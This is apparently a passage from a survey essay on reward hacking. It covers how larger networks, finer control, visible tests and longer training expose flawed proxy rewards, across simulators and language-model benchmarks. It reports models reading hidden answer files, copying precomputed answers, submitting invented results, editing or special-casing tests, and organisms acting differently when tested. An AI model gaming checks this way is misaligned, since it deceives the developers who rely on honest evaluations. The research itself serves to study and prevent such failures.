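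The result looks paradoxical until one considers what varies between the rollouts. They all come from the same policy, so much of the variation is luck. Suppose that a health authority faces a mild, a moderate and a severe outbreak. Under a small network's policy, the proxy rewards are 9, 6 and 3 and the true rewards are 8, 5 and 2. Under a larger network's policy, the proxy rewards are 11, 8 and 5 and the true rewards are 5, 2 and −1. The correlation is a perfect 1 for both policies, because mild outbreaks are better on every measure. Yet moving from the small network to the large one raises the average proxy reward from 6 to 8 and lowers the average true reward from 5 to 2. (These numbers are invented.)

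A correlation within one policy therefore shows how the two rewards vary with circumstances. Training selects among policies, so we have to compare different policies to see how that selection affects the true reward.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, based a definition of reward hacking on this observation. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes bad results from rewards that were never sensible, such as the exact opposite of what the designers wanted.

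In the merging task, Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed correlates positively with short journeys when the cars drive like people. This doesn't contradict the negative correlation that Pan and colleagues measured, because the two studies looked at different policies and Laidlaw and colleagues compared the rewards moment by moment. People hardly ever stop indefinitely on a slip road, so data on human driving contain almost no examples of the case where the proxy fails.

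The two groups also judge failure against different baselines. A larger network that did worse than a smaller one but still better than human drivers would count as a failure in the size experiment but not under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues. Designers need the comparison with an existing system to decide whether to replace it, and the comparison between sizes to learn whether extra capability improves performance on the task.

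### A smaller network and the same flaw

Steinhardt notes in his *early 2022 paper round up* that the traffic simulator's designers had suggested average speed as the reward, so the proxy was not contrived for the experiment. A year before the size experiment, *Scalable Multiagent Driving Policies For Reducing Traffic Congestion* (Cui, Macke and colleagues, 2021) showed that agents can manipulate average speed.

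Part of their case doesn't depend on training any agents. If vehicles enter a road at a constant rate, the same policies are best for raising the average speed, raising the number of vehicles that leave per hour and cutting delays. But on a road that vehicles join and leave, a controlled car can change the rate of entry by slowing down just after joining, so that the vehicles behind it have no room to enter. Those already on the road then have space to go faster. The average covers only vehicles on the simulated road, so the ones waiting outside do not lower it.

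They also used PPO to train agents on a merging road where the policy controlled a tenth of the motorway vehicles. For each reward, they made three training runs, kept the one with the highest return and tested its policy in 100 simulations.

| Training reward | Average speed (m/s) | Vehicles entering per hour | Vehicles leaving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (human drivers only) | 7.3 | 1,725 | 1,558 |
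| Average speed | 19.3 | 1,408 | 1,379 |
| The simulator benchmark's own reward | 19.0 | 1,769 | 1,725 |
| Number of vehicles leaving | 16.2 | 1,865 | 1,804 |

Training on average speed made traffic more than twice as fast as with human drivers, but 11% fewer vehicles got through. Training on the number of vehicles leaving gave a lower average speed but the best throughput. Ranking the policies by average speed alone would have put the most harmful one first.

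The policy network that did this was small, with three hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units and roughly 9,000 parameters. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues gave each car its own copy of a policy with the same hidden layers and rewarded each car only for the average speed of traffic while that car remained on the road. Some cars stopped and let the merging vehicles go past at full speed. Only 271 vehicles an hour got through, about a sixth of the number with human drivers, and even the average speed fell to 1.5 metres per second. Cui and colleagues attribute this to training getting stuck, because a car that stays on the road longer collects more reward. Adding a bonus for leaving the road raised the flow to 1,745 vehicles an hour.

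So designers don't always need a large network to find this flaw. The size at which an exploit appears depends on the rest of the set-up, including which cars the policy controls and what it can observe, so a threshold found in one traffic simulation can't be assumed to hold in another. The exploit also changed with the set-up. The policy trained by Cui and colleagues controlled cars on the motorway and could hold back the traffic behind them, while the larger networks in the size experiment kept cars on the slip road. Both exploited an average that doesn't reflect how long anyone waits.

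Designers could have found the flaw on paper by asking which vehicles the average leaves out. This takes an afternoon, and it makes sense to try it before paying for a large training run. But Cui and colleagues report observing an agent manipulating the metric, so they may have developed their argument after the training. Designers also cannot tell on paper whether an agent will learn the exploit during training, or how much harm the exploit will do.

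The benchmark's own reward did better than plain average speed, probably because its formula squares each car's shortfall from a target speed. The formula also penalises following too closely. On the invented road from earlier, eleven cars travel at 20 metres per second if the last one merges, and ten travel at 24 if it stops. Average speed is higher if the car stops. With a target of 25 and no penalty for following closely, the benchmark's formula instead gives 0.80 for merging and 0.70 for stopping, because one stationary car produces a very large squared shortfall.

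However, the benchmark's formula also favours stopping if the speeds stay the same but more than 25 cars are on the motorway. A designer who tested it only on a quiet road would wrongly conclude that it was sound.

### Later work with the same tasks

Other researchers have since used these environments mainly to test ways of preventing reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues reused the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks. They trained five agents on each proxy from different random starting points and reported the median true reward. All the scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

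| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |
| COVID | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |

The agents trained on the proxy did far worse than the base policy in all three tasks. In the traffic task, the stopped car also blocked the vehicles behind it on the slip road, so the total waiting time kept growing.

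This confirms that another group could reproduce severe hacking in these simulators. It does not replicate the effect of size, because Laidlaw and colleagues used one network size per task. They also adjusted their training settings partly to ensure hacking, since they needed a problem for their method to solve, so their results cannot show how often an ordinary training run would go wrong. Their COVID policy had only two layers of 128 units, which is another sign that hacking in these tasks does not require a very large network.

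In the original glucose task, Pan and colleagues trained the agent on health risk and judged the result by cost. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained on a reward that emphasises the cost of insulin and judged the result by health. Their agent saved insulin but let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In both versions, optimising one goal hard enough damaged the other, but harm to the patient is much easier to recognise as a failure than a higher bill.

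To prevent hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues penalise a policy for visiting situations that are rare under the base policy. Language-model training typically penalises unusual actions instead, but over a long task slight changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In the glucose task, giving a little less insulin each time is enough to make the patient ill. With their penalty, the median traffic score improved to −1.15 thousand, better than the human-like base policy's.

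One of the weaker penalty settings gave a median traffic score of −1,350 across the five runs, with a standard deviation of about 30,000. The median run behaved well, but at least one other run must have hacked the reward badly. The same network, reward and settings can therefore produce opposite outcomes depending on the random starting point. An experiment on network size that used only one run per size could put the threshold in the wrong place, or show an apparent threshold that is due to chance.

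Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) extend this approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They consider every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do well on whichever one it scores lowest on, instead of training it on the proxy alone. They report better worst-case results than the earlier method across five environments, including the traffic and COVID tasks.

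Their main theorem also helps explain why a good correlation offers less protection as agents get stronger. Let r be the correlation, g the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, and D a measure of how far the situations it visits have moved from the base policy's. If the gains are in standard deviations, the true reward improves by at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(D − g²).

With a correlation of 0.9 and a gain of 1, the true reward is certain to improve by at least 0.46 if D is 2, but could fall by as much as 0.41 if D is 10. There is no guarantee for a policy that enters situations the base policy never visits. A larger network will not necessarily stray further from ordinary behaviour, but if the proxy rewards it for doing so, the correlation that made the proxy look safe no longer guarantees that the true reward will improve.

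*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses the same tasks to test a way of repairing the reward itself. The method trains an agent on the proxy, collects preferences between its rollouts and those of a safe reference policy, uses them to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and then repeats the process. When the proxy has ranked a pair of rollouts wrongly, the method tries to lower the reward for the worse one rather than raise it for the better one. It matched or beat the alternatives tested and needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

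Such a repair works only if the agent has found the exploit. If a small network merges as intended, people see nothing to object to in its rollouts, and the reward for stopping on the slip road stays unchanged. Designers who repair a reward with a small network and later train a larger one would need to collect preferences again.

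## Finer actions and sharper observations

Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied action resolution and observation fidelity, each in a single environment. As either increased, the true reward fell while the proxy reward hardly changed, though observation fidelity had only a small effect.

### Rounding the accelerator

In the traffic task, Pan and colleagues rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a step size, ε, so a smaller ε gave finer control. If the network outputs 0.37 metres per second squared, the car's acceleration is 0 with ε = 1, 0.5 with ε = 0.5, and 0.4 with ε = 0.1.

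An agent can make up for some of the control it loses to rounding by alternating between coarse actions. With ε = 0.5, a car can slow down at an average of 0.3 by braking at 0.5 in three steps out of five and coasting in the other two. Rounding matters most when the agent needs a precise action at a specific moment.

Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and compared several values of ε. As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell.

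A proxy reward can stay nearly flat while the harm grows, because different behaviours can earn almost the same score. Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point per parcel. Each doorframe it scratches does 10 points of harm, but the proxy deducts only 1. A robot with coarse steering keeps to the wide corridors, delivers 1,000 parcels and scratches nothing. Finer steering lets it use a narrow shortcut, so it delivers 1,011 parcels and scratches 10 doorframes. The proxy reward rises from 1,000 to 1,001, while the true reward falls from 1,000 to 911. If even finer steering opens a second shortcut like the first, the proxy reward rises to 1,002 and the true reward falls to 822. Training can favour the shortcuts even for such a small gain, but someone comparing only the proxy rewards would conclude that the steering made almost no difference.

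A flat proxy reward also makes it harder to identify the cause of the harm. The finer controllers may have gained slightly from a harmful behaviour, as the robot does, or training may have drifted among behaviours with equal proxy reward. Repeated runs would help to distinguish these explanations, because a small advantage should lower the true reward in nearly every run, whereas drift should lower it in only some. If the cause is drift, even a slight extra penalty for the harm should correct it.

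Pan and colleagues describe how their larger networks behaved but not how their finer controllers did, so any exploit the finer controllers found is unknown. The experiment used only one environment and one network size, so it shows that finer control can accompany a lower true reward but not how often this happens.

### Acting more often

Pan and colleagues explain why precise actions make an agent more capable with the example of a car that corrects its course every millisecond instead of every second. In that example, the change is in how often the agent acts, which rounding does not affect. Researchers in robot control usually study action frequency by making the agent repeat each action for several time steps.

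*Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues, 2020) shows that repeating actions cannot raise the reward of the best policy. When the agent can observe the full state, the best action depends on that state alone, so the best fast policy earns at least as much as the best slow one. This is true even though a fast policy that looks only at the current state cannot copy a slow one exactly, because it would have to remember its last action and count the steps until the next choice. The conclusion of the nested-policies argument therefore holds for control frequency too.

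Training may not find that policy, however. Holding the brake for a second visibly widens the gap to the car in front, but holding it for a millisecond changes almost nothing, so an agent that acts every millisecond needs far more experience to learn whether braking helped. *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) also describes this difficulty. The agent must also plan over more decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, its effective horizon is 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100 decisions. If each action lasts four steps, the discount factor per decision is about 0.961 and the horizon is about 25 decisions.

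Experiments on simulated robots show both effects. In *Learning to Locomote* (2020), walking and hopping robots did best when they chose a new action at every step, while a running robot was not very sensitive to how often it chose. Agents that repeated actions also made fewer learning updates for the same amount of simulated time, so extra training may explain part of the advantage of choosing at every step. *Dream to Control* (2019) found that repeating each action twice worked best across its tasks, though with only two runs per setting. According to *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2019), repeating actions stabilises training but adds a lag that can keep the agent from learning the best policy.

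These experiments measured task performance, not reward hacking. They matter for stress testing because they show that the agent with the finest control is not always the strongest. Designers could try several action durations and look most closely at whichever agent earns the most proxy reward.

### Exploits that need precision

Fine control can also expose errors in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples from programs that repeatedly select and vary high-scoring candidates. In one, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to swim. Some twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. The simulator used Euler's method, which treats velocity as constant during each short time step. That worked well for ordinary movement, but errors built up when the creatures moved fast.

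Such errors can become large even in a simulation of a simple spring. If the spring oscillates at ω radians per second and each time step lasts h seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. When ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 10% over 1,000 steps. If the spring oscillates ten times faster, the same 1,000 steps multiply the energy by about 21,000. A trial with coarse control could miss this flaw, because an agent that had to hold each action for many steps could not move back and forth fast enough to exploit it.

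The simulator's precision also matters. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, a simulator of soft robots took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, to save computation. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator pushed them back up so hard that the robots vibrated across the floor.

Some exploits don't need precision. Software evolved to brake landing aircraft applied a force so large that the calculation overflowed and registered it as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. In a tic-tac-toe competition on an unlimited board, one evolved player won many games by making moves so far away that its opponents' programs ran out of memory. That player benefited from a wide range of possible moves, so designers would miss this kind of exploit if they varied only how finely an agent can act.

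Lehman and colleagues picked their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions partly because they were interesting, so the collection cannot show how common such exploits are. The same is true of the 26 accounts from across machine learning that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) added in *AI Finds A Way*, some of which describe systems that broke limits their developers had thought unbreakable.

### Testing more people

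Pan and colleagues varied observation fidelity in the COVID task by raising the rate at which the simulated health authority tests people at random. The proxy reward again ignored political cost. With more testing, the policy earned a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

More tests give earlier warning. If 2% of a large city is infected, a random sample of 10 people has an 82% chance of containing no infected person, while a sample of 100 has a 13% chance. A policy with better information could therefore tighten restrictions sooner and lose political support, as the larger networks did. Pan and colleagues do not report whether policies with more test data behaved this way.

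The drop was small and came from one environment with one proxy. Like the result for larger networks, it depends on how heavily the true reward weights unrest. The drop is therefore weak evidence that sharper observations increase reward hacking in general.

Better observations can cause a different problem if they let an agent distinguish a test from normal operation. Lehman and colleagues describe how Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and organisms evolved that stopped replicating when they received those inputs. Once Ofria randomised the inputs, organisms evolved that used their speed-boosting abilities only some of the time, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He solved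 the problem by tracking replication rates in the normal environment. A stress-test run could fail in the same way if designers measured the true reward under conditions that the agent could recognise.

### Adding noise to the simulator

Robot researchers have long worried about controllers that work only in an unrealistically precise simulator. *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality* lists precautions against this, including basing the simulator on data from a real robot and adding noise to the simulated sensor readings and movements. The noise makes observations and actions less exact, so it counteracts finer actions and sharper observations.

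Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested the idea on a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres wide. They evolved neural networks in simulation to avoid obstacles or to approach a lamp, then ran them on the real robot. They set the simulator's noise to zero, to the level measured on the robot, or to twice that level. They made five runs for each task and noise level, and scored the resulting behaviour by eye out of 10.

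| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best average on every measure. The size of the differences is uncertain because there were so few runs and the scores were subjective, but the behaviours show what went wrong. For obstacle avoidance, the networks earned a high score by driving fast and in straight lines. In the noise-free simulator, one network turned the robot by exactly ninety degrees each time and circled the arena forever. The real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where its controller was blind.

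Too much noise also created an exploit. One controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors received barely enough light to register. In the doubly noisy simulator, random fluctuations sometimes raised both readings together and drove the robot forward. This seldom happened on the real robot, so the robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the rear wall. Jakobi and colleagues had also suggested that extra noise might cover up a simulator's other flaws, but they called their evidence inconclusive.

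Noise protects best against exploits that need precision. Suppose an exploit works only if the robot turns within 0.1 degrees of ninety, and the noise in its turns has a standard deviation of 1 degree. The robot will get one turn right about 8% of the time, and four in a row about 4 times in 100,000. The same noise would do little to stop a car from waiting on a slip road, because the car only has to stay out of the way.

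Designers can use this difference by running the stress test twice. A run without noise is more likely to reveal exploits that depend on precision, and a second run with realistic noise shows whether those exploits would work in practice. If an exploit disappears, the simulator's precision is probably at fault, but if it remains, the designers should look for a flaw in the reward or a larger error in the simulator.

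### More tools and longer workflows

A language model's actions are text, so it has no setting quite like ε. The closest equivalents are giving the model more tools, such as commands for reading and editing files, and longer workflows, in which it does more before it finishes. But a smaller ε adds values between existing ones, whereas a new tool adds a new kind of action, which makes it more like the distant moves in the tic-tac-toe competition.

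In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added file commands to a collection of text games while keeping every move from the original games. The files contained planted exploits. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, one file held the answer. Another contained source code with a bug that filled in the missing letters of any guess that was too short. Software could detect each exploit without a person or another model judging the attempt.

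Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer in a file and tested six levels of difficulty for reaching it. At the easiest level, the prompt gave the file's location. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and buried among many folders, with the key in a separate folder. They ran five models 30 times at each level, and hack rates fell as the answer became harder to reach. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time at the easiest level and never at any other.

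The easiest level is hard to interpret, because a model told where to find the answer might reasonably treat it as a permitted hint. The standard Wordle prompt did not forbid reading other files. In a separate test, explicit instructions not to cheat reduced hacking but did not eliminate it, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain all the cheating.

Having a tool is therefore not enough, since a model must also find a way to use it. Policies discover exploits in a similar way during reinforcement learning, but these models did not learn between games. The researchers gave already trained models an opportunity and recorded whether they took it, whereas Pan and colleagues measured what training on a flawed proxy reward produces.

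*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) examined how exploit rates vary with workflow length in 13 models released in 2024 and 2025. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files, and each can be part of a chain in which later steps need earlier results. Across single tasks, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In chains, exploits were rare at one or two steps, became somewhat more common up to four, rose sharply at five and then levelled off or fell slightly.

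Thaman attributes the jump at five steps to the structure of the tasks. In the first four steps, a model can check its own intermediate results. At the fifth, the grader starts checking results against data or conditions the model cannot see, such as a hidden test set. The jump is therefore weak evidence of a capability threshold, because the tools and the models stayed the same.

Longer chains also give models more chances to cheat. With a constant 2% chance of an exploit at each step, about 10% of five-step chains and 13% of seven-step chains would contain one. The rate would rise steadily with length, without a jump or a plateau. The sample is also small. Thirteen models ran five chains each at every length, so the average exploit rate of 8.1% at five steps represents about five of 65 chains.

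A test with smaller tasks suggests that length may matter by itself. Thaman also chained together simple jobs, such as validating email addresses and comparing version numbers, with no equivalent change at the fifth step. Their exploit rates still followed a similar trend at a lower level, averaging 2.3% at five steps. Researchers could separate the two explanations by moving the hidden check to the third step and seeing whether the jump moves with it.

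Longer workflows, unlike finer control, also make honest work more demanding. In harder versions of the tasks, honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available exploits stayed the same. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3. Roth and colleagues also found more hacking in most settings when they made games harder, for instance by allowing two Wordle guesses instead of six. By contrast, a smaller ε doesn't make merging onto a motorway more laborious. So hacking may rise with workflow length because honest work takes more effort, whether or not the agent can do more.

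### Visible tests

For observations, the closest equivalent is how much of the tests or grading a language model can see. The comparison is again loose, because the simulated health authority learns about the epidemic from more testing, while a model can learn from visible tests how it will be scored, which is particularly useful for exploiting a proxy reward.

In one run of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checks submissions, noticed that it never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented results. In another run, o3 listed the files next to its task, found the precomputed answers and copied them. This took two tool calls, while an honest solution takes roughly eight. When Thaman restricted file access, the exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 4.1%. Adding three other protections, including stricter checks and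 randomised intermediate files, lowered the rate to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports a larger contrast. The model o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and drew the model's attention to doing so. But the second set may also have been harder, and it used different software to connect the model to its tools, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of visibility.

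In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) came closer to separating what a model can see from what it can do. They altered coding tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. When models could read and edit the tests, cheating was common. When the tests were hidden, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but performance on the original, solvable tasks also suffered. With read-only access, performance on the original tasks recovered and models could no longer cheat by editing the tests. This reduced cheating most in models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests.

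Making the tests read-only did not prevent other exploits. A model could write code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeded. Removing an action therefore stops only the exploits that need it, while hiding the tests removes information that many exploits rely on.

Feedback had a smaller effect. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions and reported which tests had failed, the average cheating rate rose from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%. The models received both more information and more attempts, so the experiment cannot show which increased cheating.

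Designers who want to stress-test the reward for a coding agent could train one agent that can only read the tests and another that can also edit them, even if the planned policy will do neither. An exploit that requires editing would be irrelevant as long as the planned policy can't edit the tests, but one found by reading them deserves more concern, because the planned policy might still discover it by trial and error.

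## Longer training and more samples

An agent also gains optimization power when it trains for more steps, or when it draws many answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In several experiments the true reward rose at first and fell later, so a test that stops too early shows only the rise.

### The Riverraid agent

Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps in one environment, Riverraid. They wanted the plane to stay alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly, but the proxy reward penalised jerky movement too lightly. The proxy and true rewards rose together early in training, but further training raised the proxy reward and lowered the true reward.

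Suppose, for example, that the true reward is the number of frames survived minus 1 for every jerky movement, while the proxy deducts only 0.1.

| Stage of training | Frames survived | Jerky movements | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 500 | 50 | 495 | 450 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 300 | 1,970 | 1,700 |
| Late | 2,300 | 900 | 2,210 | 1,400 |

At first the agent learns to fly, which improves both rewards. Once it flies well, each additional frame of survival takes more jerky movements. Between the middle and late stages, it survives 300 more frames by making 600 more jerky movements, a gain of half a frame per movement. Any gain between 0.1 and 1 frame per jerky movement raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

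In the network-size experiment, a Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight appeared harmless. It is probably the same proxy as in the longer-training experiment, although Pan and colleagues describe the true objective as scoring points in one place and staying alive in the other. If it is the same, more training exposed a flaw that larger networks did not. Networks of every size may have stopped on the same side of the turning point, in which case comparing them would show no trend. Designers who vary only one setting can therefore miss a flaw that varying another would have exposed.

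Of the four settings, training length also takes the least compute to vary. Designers can save copies of the policy during a single run and measure the true reward of each, whereas every extra network size needs its own run. However, many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the planned end of the run, so a longer run follows a different schedule from the start, and its early part doesn't exactly match the planned run.

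### A formula for the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI measured the same pattern in language models. Their proxy was a reward model, a network that learns to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring the true reward with people would have taken too many judgements, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, stood in for them. The researchers had the gold model compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

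They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which leaves the model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold reward over the starting model. These formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

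Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method and each reward model has its own α and β. Roughly, α describes how quickly the gold reward rises, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold reward peaked later. The formula for reinforcement learning fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd² and the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

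Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. The peak is then at d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which reaches 4 when n is about 147.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

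With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 0.82, when d = 2.72. At twice that distance, the gain is still 0.50, or 61% of the peak, whereas the best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice its own peak distance. Because the gain declines more gently under reinforcement learning, designers who look only slightly past the peak could mistake the decline for noise.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold rewards accurately. This is good evidence that the decline can be regular enough to forecast. However, sixty times as many samples increase d by only 30%, so the extension was smaller than it sounds. Fitting the curve also requires gold rewards at many values of n, which may be impractical for a designer who relies on human judgement. The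 proxy rewards, which take no extra work to collect, were harder to fit.

The curves are smooth because they average over many prompts, but the gold reward on a single prompt fluctuates. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy reward, but its gold reward was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. Few people would rate the pothole answer above the sponge, as the gold model did. The gold model's scores only approximate human judgement, and an exploit that both models score highly would not show up in the curves.

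Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's judgements of the answers well, but a curve with a d² term, as in the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the data are not evidence for the logarithm over the d² term. When they allowed the model to move far from its starting point, it usually performed best after about a quarter of one pass through the training data. A planned run can therefore extend past the peak, and designers need to evaluate early copies of the policy as well as late ones.

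Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can actively manipulate the proxy, which their own models were too weak to do. Today's coding agents can rewrite the tests that score them, so there is little reason to expect the curves to describe how these agents behave.

### Sampling as a cheap stress test

Best-of-n sampling needs no training, so designers can use it before committing to a run. They could take 100 prompts, draw 1,000 answers to each from the starting model and score them all with the proxy reward. For each prompt, people would judge only the top-scoring answers from samples of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, or 400 answers in total. The MiMo-V2.6 run used about 100,000 answers, the same number as this test, in four training steps. If people judge the best of 1,000 to be worse than the best of 100, the reward has a flaw, and the designers can read the top-scoring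 answers to find it.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. This makes the method useful for testing, though it is a drawback when the goal is to improve answers. Theory also gives some reason to expect that sampling and training will find similar flaws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. The equivalence applies to an ideal learner, and real training runs can produce different results.

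Best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model already produces, which is its main weakness. It raises the probability of any one answer by a factor of n at most. When n is 1,000, an exploit that appears once in a million answers would win on at most one prompt in a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each success makes the next more likely. An answer with a starting probability of e^−30 would take about ten trillion draws to find, but training can reach it through many small changes. A good result from best-of-n is therefore little evidence about exploits that the starting model hardly ever attempts.

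### Why KL divergence cannot compare the two methods

We cannot match best-of-n to reinforcement learning by KL divergence, for example by choosing the n that gives the same divergence as the planned training run. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it again. The divergence of best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of n, while in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

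A model can also move far from its starting point without affecting either reward. Suppose it begins one answer in a thousand with a certain harmless phrase, and training happens to make it do so every time. That alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the divergence, which is more than choosing the best of 1,000 answers adds. Conversely, some small changes can greatly alter what a model does.

The proxy reward is a better measure for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n, since both optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward, the two methods produced similar curves. Reinforcement learning at first needed a higher proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked at a higher gold reward. Designers could estimate the proxy reward the planned run will reach, then increase n until best-of-n passes it.

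Even for best-of-n alone, the usual formula for the divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper limit, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a model gives just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice among the n draws. Long essays usually meet this condition, but one-word answers do not.

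Developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold reward once they had moved equally far from the starting model, so the penalty affected gold reward much as stopping the run early would. A stress-test run could therefore omit the penalty and reach the decline in gold reward in fewer steps, although Gao and colleagues caution that their finding may depend on their training settings.

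### How preference data moves the limit

A reward model that has learned from more comparisons should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues saw this but could not find a clean formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the largest possible gain in gold reward grows roughly as

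√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is small, the policy cannot concentrate on the best answers even if the reward model can identify them. If M is small, the comparisons do not contain enough information to identify the best answers, so increasing K further does not help.

The square root comes from the size of the largest of many random draws. Aouad and colleagues treat the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws lies at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, which is 3.0σ for 100 draws and 4.3σ for 10,000. Comparing M pairs involves at most 2M answers, so the data can identify only the best of those 2M. If a fraction p of all answers suits a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

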